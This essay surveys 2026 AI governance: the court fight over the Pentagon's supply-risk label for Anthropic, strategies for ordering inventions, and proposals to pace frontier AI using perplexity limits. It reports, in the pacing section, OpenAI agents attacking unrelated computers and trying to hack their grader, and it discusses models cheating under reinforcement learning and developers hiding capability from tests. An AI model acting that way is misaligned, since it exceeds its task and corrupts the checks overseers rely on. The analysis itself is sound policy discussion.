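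Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users. In one incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The majority also relied on a dispute about a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the operation, and the Pentagon said this made it doubt that the software would keep working. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object.

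Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering sabotage and deception but not a contractor that openly enforced limits on the use of its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Unpredictability is also a questionable reason for exclusion. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), but that would be equally true of a replacement from OpenAI or Google.

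The rulings can both be right about what the two laws mean, because the laws define the risk differently, but they conflict over the government's motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that Katsas concluded the cause was the refused contract term, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. Lin concluded it was the publicity, because the restrictions had also been in place for two years without trouble. The timing alone cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal of the term. But Lin also had the Pentagon's own memorandum, in which it complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

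On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

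### Who should decide on lawful uses

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, the armed forces would have to follow many different private policies. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, makes a more practical objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that uncertainty arises when the supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses.

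Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, the arrangement could have been unworkable in an emergency such as a missile attack.

Anthropic's side can answer that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government writes many of the rules and interprets some of them in secret. American agencies can already buy some personal data, such as people's movements, that they might need a warrant to collect directly, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a record of someone's life. Anthropic may also know better than the Pentagon where its product fails. It can warn against unreliable uses without claiming authority over the military, just as a drone manufacturer can warn against flying in high winds.

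Anthropic also had much less control than the word "veto" suggests. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or change or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed. Its restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. The appeals court replied that Anthropic still shapes every new version through training and that the military cannot use old versions forever.

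These claims are compatible as long as the government can buy elsewhere. It can insist on its terms, and the company can decline the work, as Anthropic did when it offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. The Pentagon may also reasonably keep Claude out of systems that contractors build for it, since the same uncertainty would arise there. Operational need is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's original order, which barred contractors from doing business with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military.

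### Whether a refused use passes to a rival

A common argument against refusing is that someone else will do the work anyway. Its strength depends on how many others could do it. Suppose three companies could supply a system, and each has an 80% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 51%. With ten companies, the chance that all refuse falls to 11%.

However, the government's response to one company's refusal affects what other companies decide. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, while its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may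 become more careful about publicising disputes with the department, so future refusals might be quieter.

Employees of OpenAI and Google put some pressure in the other direction by filing, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so they have some reason to listen to their staff.

Earlier refusals had mixed results. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon expanded the project with other contractors, including Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Drug companies had more effect when they refused to supply American states with drugs for executions. From about 2011, manufacturers and the European Union restricted sales, and by 2016 no maker of federally approved drugs openly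 sold them for this purpose. States postponed executions, bought from small pharmacies that mix their own drugs, or turned to other methods. The refusals made executions harder but did not end them, and they had this effect only because nearly every manufacturer joined in.

In Anthropic's case, some work clearly went to a competitor. One of its partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a use that had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. But there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either of the forbidden purposes, or that it would have used Claude for them. If Parnell described the Pentagon's intentions truthfully, Anthropic's refusal may not have prevented anything so far.

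To find out, investigators would need to know whether, before February 2026, any military programme was waiting for permission to use Claude in a forbidden way. If one was, they could check whether it went ahead with another model, how much later, and with how much human control. A long delay or a cancelled programme would show that the refusal had changed what the military did. If the programme went ahead on time with a model just as good, the refusal would have changed only the supplier. If the substitute was less reliable, the refusal could have made things worse, since Anthropic's main objection to autonomous weapons was that an AI might make deadly mistakes.

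Anthropic's refusal may also have influenced the terms that other companies obtained. If drafts of OpenAI's agreement showed that the Pentagon accepted limits on surveillance only after the public dispute, Anthropic would have affected how the military may use AI despite losing the work. Comparing contracts from before and after February could show this, but not whether the military kept to the terms. Checking that would require the military's own records of use, which Anthropic could not see even when it was the supplier, but which Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general could request.

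## Choosing what to build first, and how fast

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about a technology that already existed. Governments, companies and donors can also act earlier, by influencing which technologies arrive first. People who favour this approach accept much of the argument that technological progress is inevitable. They expect somebody to invent nearly everything useful eventually, so they try to speed up protective inventions and delay dangerous ones.

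### Putting inventions in a safer order

In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that a ban could permanently stop a technology with large commercial value, at least if making it took no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. If a few factories ignore a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, most of the ozone survives. But a single breach of a ban on machines or microbes that copy themselves could be fatal. Bostrom thought people still had some power over the order of inventions. For example, they could fund vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying work on biological weapons. He called this differential technological development.

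In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They sorted technologies by their effect on risk. A risk-increasing technology creates a danger or makes one worse. A safety technology modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm. A defensive technology protects people from the risky technology's effects without changing it. A substitute provides much the same benefit with less risk. The table applies these categories to energy and to research on viruses.

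| Category | Energy | Virus research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Coal-fired power stations | Methods for making a virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the chimney | Genetic changes that stop a virus from multiplying outside the laboratory |
| Defensive | Sea walls | Vaccines against whole families of viruses |
| Substitute | Solar panels | Harmless particles that enter cells as a virus does but cannot reproduce |

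How people respond to a technology can change which category it belongs in. Carbon capture might keep coal stations open for longer. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defence, partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

### Buterin's case for decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published his own version in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just written a manifesto urging people to speed up technology in general. Buterin agreed that most technology has been very good for people but thought its direction mattered as well as its speed. He called his alternative "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration.

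Buterin argues that people are freer and safer where defence is easier than attack. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent. He therefore wants more technologies that protect people without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. His examples include air filters, encryption, and the system on the social network X that attaches a correction to a post only if users who normally disagree with each other find it helpful.

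His second condition is decentralisation, because an authority strong enough to protect everyone could also oppress them. Encryption satisfies both conditions, though it protects criminals as well as their victims. But the two conditions can conflict. Screening DNA orders is defensive, but it works best when every supplier follows the same rules and reports to the authorities.

In January 2025 Buterin added two measures in case AI advanced too quickly for defences to keep up. He preferred to start with legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could keep one country's data centres running while switching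 off the rest. But governments would have to agree on the scheme before the emergency, and chips already in use would still run without signatures.

### What solar power shows

Solar power is the most successful case of governments promoting a substitute. In the 1950s its main use was on satellites, where almost any price was acceptable. According to Max Roser of Our World in Data, the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019.

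Public money paid for much of that progress. The United States funded early research, and Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. From 2000 a German law guaranteed the owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, more than three times what households paid for electricity. Chinese companies, with help from local governments, built huge factories to serve the German market and then others. Researchers at MIT estimated in 2018 that the cost of panels fell by 97% between 1980 and 2012, and that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the decline.

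Such policies worked because making more panels taught companies how to make them cheaply. The price has fallen by roughly 20% each time the total number ever installed has doubled. After $d$ doublings, a panel that once cost $C_0$ costs about

$$C = C_0 \times 0.8^{d}.$$

The world had about 1 gigawatt of solar panels in 2000 and 1,000 gigawatts in 2022, or about ten doublings. By the formula, the price should have fallen to about 11% of its starting level, and it fell further. Early subsidies were especially effective because the first doubling took only one more gigawatt, while the tenth took about 500. Germany's electricity customers paid tens of billions of euros for these subsidies, and everyone who has bought a panel since has benefited.

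It is less clear whether solar power displaced coal. Between 2000 and 2024, the world's annual solar generation grew from about 1 terawatt-hour to 2,100. Coal generation also grew, from about 5,700 terawatt-hours to 10,600, because demand for electricity doubled. So for most of that time, solar power supplemented coal instead of replacing it.

Coal would probably have grown more without solar. If coal stations had generated all of 2024's solar electricity, they would have had to produce 20% more than they did. That is an upper limit, since gas would have supplied some of that electricity and people would have gone without some of it. Solar may also have begun to replace fossil fuels outright. The research group Ember found that in the first half of 2025, solar and wind generation grew by a combined 403 terawatt-hours while demand grew by 369, and fossil generation fell slightly.

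Coal use fell faster where governments also acted against it directly. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal station in September 2024. A carbon tax, gas and wind power contributed more to this decline than solar panels did. Sandbrink and his co-authors recommend advancing the safer technology and delaying the dangerous one, and the British case suggests that doing both helps. A cheap substitute also makes the delay easier for voters to accept.

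Germany made solar panels cheaper without needing any other country's agreement. Competition helped too, because manufacturers spread the safer technology further when they cut prices. But the first practical solar cell dates from 1954, so solar power took about seventy years to begin reducing fossil generation. That may be too slow for AI, where open models take only months to catch up with closed ones in hacking.

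### When protection and harm need the same skill

Solar panels don't help anyone burn coal, but an AI that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, so nobody can invent a purely defensive version first. Developers can only give defenders earlier access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026), who works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, expects each new dual-use capability to set off its own urgent effort to put it to good use before malicious people misuse it. He also expects these efforts to overlap.

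Funders can partly avoid the problem by choosing defences that attackers cannot use to do harm. Some programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most of the memory errors that attackers exploit, and preventing these errors gives attackers nothing they can use. As Google wrote more of the new code for its Android phone system in such languages, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Similarly, an air filter in a school removes a virus whether it came from a laboratory or spread naturally, and nobody can use the filter to design a more dangerous virus.

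Such defences are often slow and dull to install, and may have no obvious buyer. A company can charge for an AI that finds flaws, but few parents would pay extra for a school with cleaner air. Public money may therefore do more good when spent on these defences than in fields where companies already compete.

### Knowing early enough

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described another difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, it has become so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, makes it hard to decide which inventions should come first.

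Refrigerators are a good example. Early ones used poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Around 1930 chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which don't burn and are barely toxic. Under Sandbrink's categories, they would have counted as an excellent substitute. In 1974 two other chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by then they were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. One group of replacements, the HFCs, didn't deplete the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

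Nobody in 1930 could have been expected to foresee this. But the dilemma is less serious when the harm is already known. Governments in 2000 already knew coal was harmful and could see that a cheaper alternative would help. Sandbrink and his co-authors argue that the approach can still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread.

Funders can also choose defences useful against many threats. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $25 million to work on RNA medicines, without knowing which disease would come next. Moderna had a COVID-19 vaccine in human trials about nine weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can easily correct when they prove harmful. By that standard, a developer should be slower to publish a model's weights, which it can't recall, than to offer the same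 model as a service.

### Attackers need only one opening

An invention protects nobody until people use it. Suppose each of a company's 500 computers has a 99% chance of being fully patched. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 500 are patched is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1%. An attacker who needs only one unpatched computer will almost certainly find one.

Partial defence works much better against contagious diseases than in a network, where 99% coverage still leaves an opening for attack. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once more than two-thirds of people are immune, because the average case then infects fewer than one other person. A defence that protects 70% of the population can therefore stop the epidemic.

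Defenders can improve their odds by adding layers, because attackers rarely want only to break into one computer. If stealing a company's data takes five steps and the defenders have an even chance of catching each one, the attacker completes all five unnoticed about 3% of the time. Funders should therefore ask how many people must adopt a defence before it works, as well as when somebody could invent it.

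### Slowing down so that protection can catch up

If a defence would arrive too late, people can also slow down the dangerous capability. This helps only if some part of the defence doesn't slow down with it. Suppose a harmful AI capability is 12 months away. The defence needs 4 months of further AI progress and then 10 months of installation, so it comes 2 months too late. If AI advances at half the speed, the capability arrives after 24 months and the defence after $8 + 10 = 18$ months, which is 6 months early. But if the defence depended entirely on 14 months of AI progress, the same slowdown would delay it to 28 months, making it 4 months late instead of 2.

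In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes this kind of argument for slowing AI now. He thinks calls to pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He says current models offer plenty to study, and that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was also alarmed by AI starting to speed up its own development, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them.

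Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

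Within weeks, the Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

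### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do.

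As a yardstick, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Models first learn by pretraining: they read a vast amount of text and practise predicting the next token. To test a model, researchers give it $N$ tokens of text it has not seen and record the probability $p_i$ it gave to each correct token. The log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i,$$

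and the perplexity is $e^{L}$. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. Lower scores are better, so a limit would be a score that companies promise not to go below.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had published the company's scores eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The table gives figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as the formula does.

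| OpenAI model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The measure is simple to calculate, and it has kept tracking progress while many other tests have become too easy. It also registers improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. But the table shows how hard it would be to choose a limit. The change from 40% to 47% looks small, and nobody could have predicted from the scores alone that groundbreaking mathematics would appear at 0.76.

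Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair so far, since Altman and Brockman named no number. A moving limit could still restrain companies if someone else decided when their safeguards were good enough.

### What the measure misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores too and welcomed the search for a shared measure. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, the training stage after pretraining.

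OpenAI's own models support the first objection. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on general capability. Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores despite being released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set in 2023 could have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

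Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their scores are 1.00 and 0.77. Testers could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead. Differences in training data would be harder to correct for. A developer could make a model look weaker by leaving the kind of text that appears in the test out of its training data, then train it on that material after the test.

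The push towards reinforcement learning might be the worst effect, because a model rewarded for good results on tasks may learn to cheat to get them. Companies that stopped at the limit could also use the time to find better training methods, then advance suddenly once the limit loosened.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These measures are closer to what worries Amodei, but they are harder to define. If a researcher chooses an experiment and an AI designs, runs and interprets it, people could reasonably disagree about how much of the work the AI did.

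### What would bind rivals

Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which shows that a company can restrain itself for a while. A lasting promise is harder to keep if rivals use the time to catch up. In the 2013 race model, limiting only the leader would narrow its advantage and make the race more dangerous.

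OpenAI's proposal would need a specific number and a common test to bind a rival, with outsiders running the test on text that no developer had seen. The testers would need access to unreleased models, since those are usually the most capable. They would also need a second measure covering reinforcement learning. Such a test could expose fewer secrets than most inspections, because a score doesn't show how a model was made, though Pachocki acknowledges that even the score gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

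Anthropic's preferred measures would need more intrusive checking, because somebody would have to see how researchers work and what the computing power is used for. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, have legal authority. An evaluator invited by a company can report a broken promise, but the company might end the arrangement.

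Companies may also need the government's permission to cooperate, since competition law generally restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. A law could bind American companies that never signed an agreement and punish those that cheated, but it would not bind the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai.

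An agreement with China would have to overcome the inspection problems that Daley and others describe, and the two sides would start from unequal positions. Amodei wants the United States to seek Chinese cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. China might see a limit agreed on those terms as a way to preserve the American lead, and would probably ask for something in return, such as more chips or a share in the benefits of the most advanced models. Amodei also rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

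Even if every country obeyed a limit on future models, it would do little about misuse of models below the limit, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download. The limit would give people time to repair their software and improve DNA screening, but they would still have to do that work.
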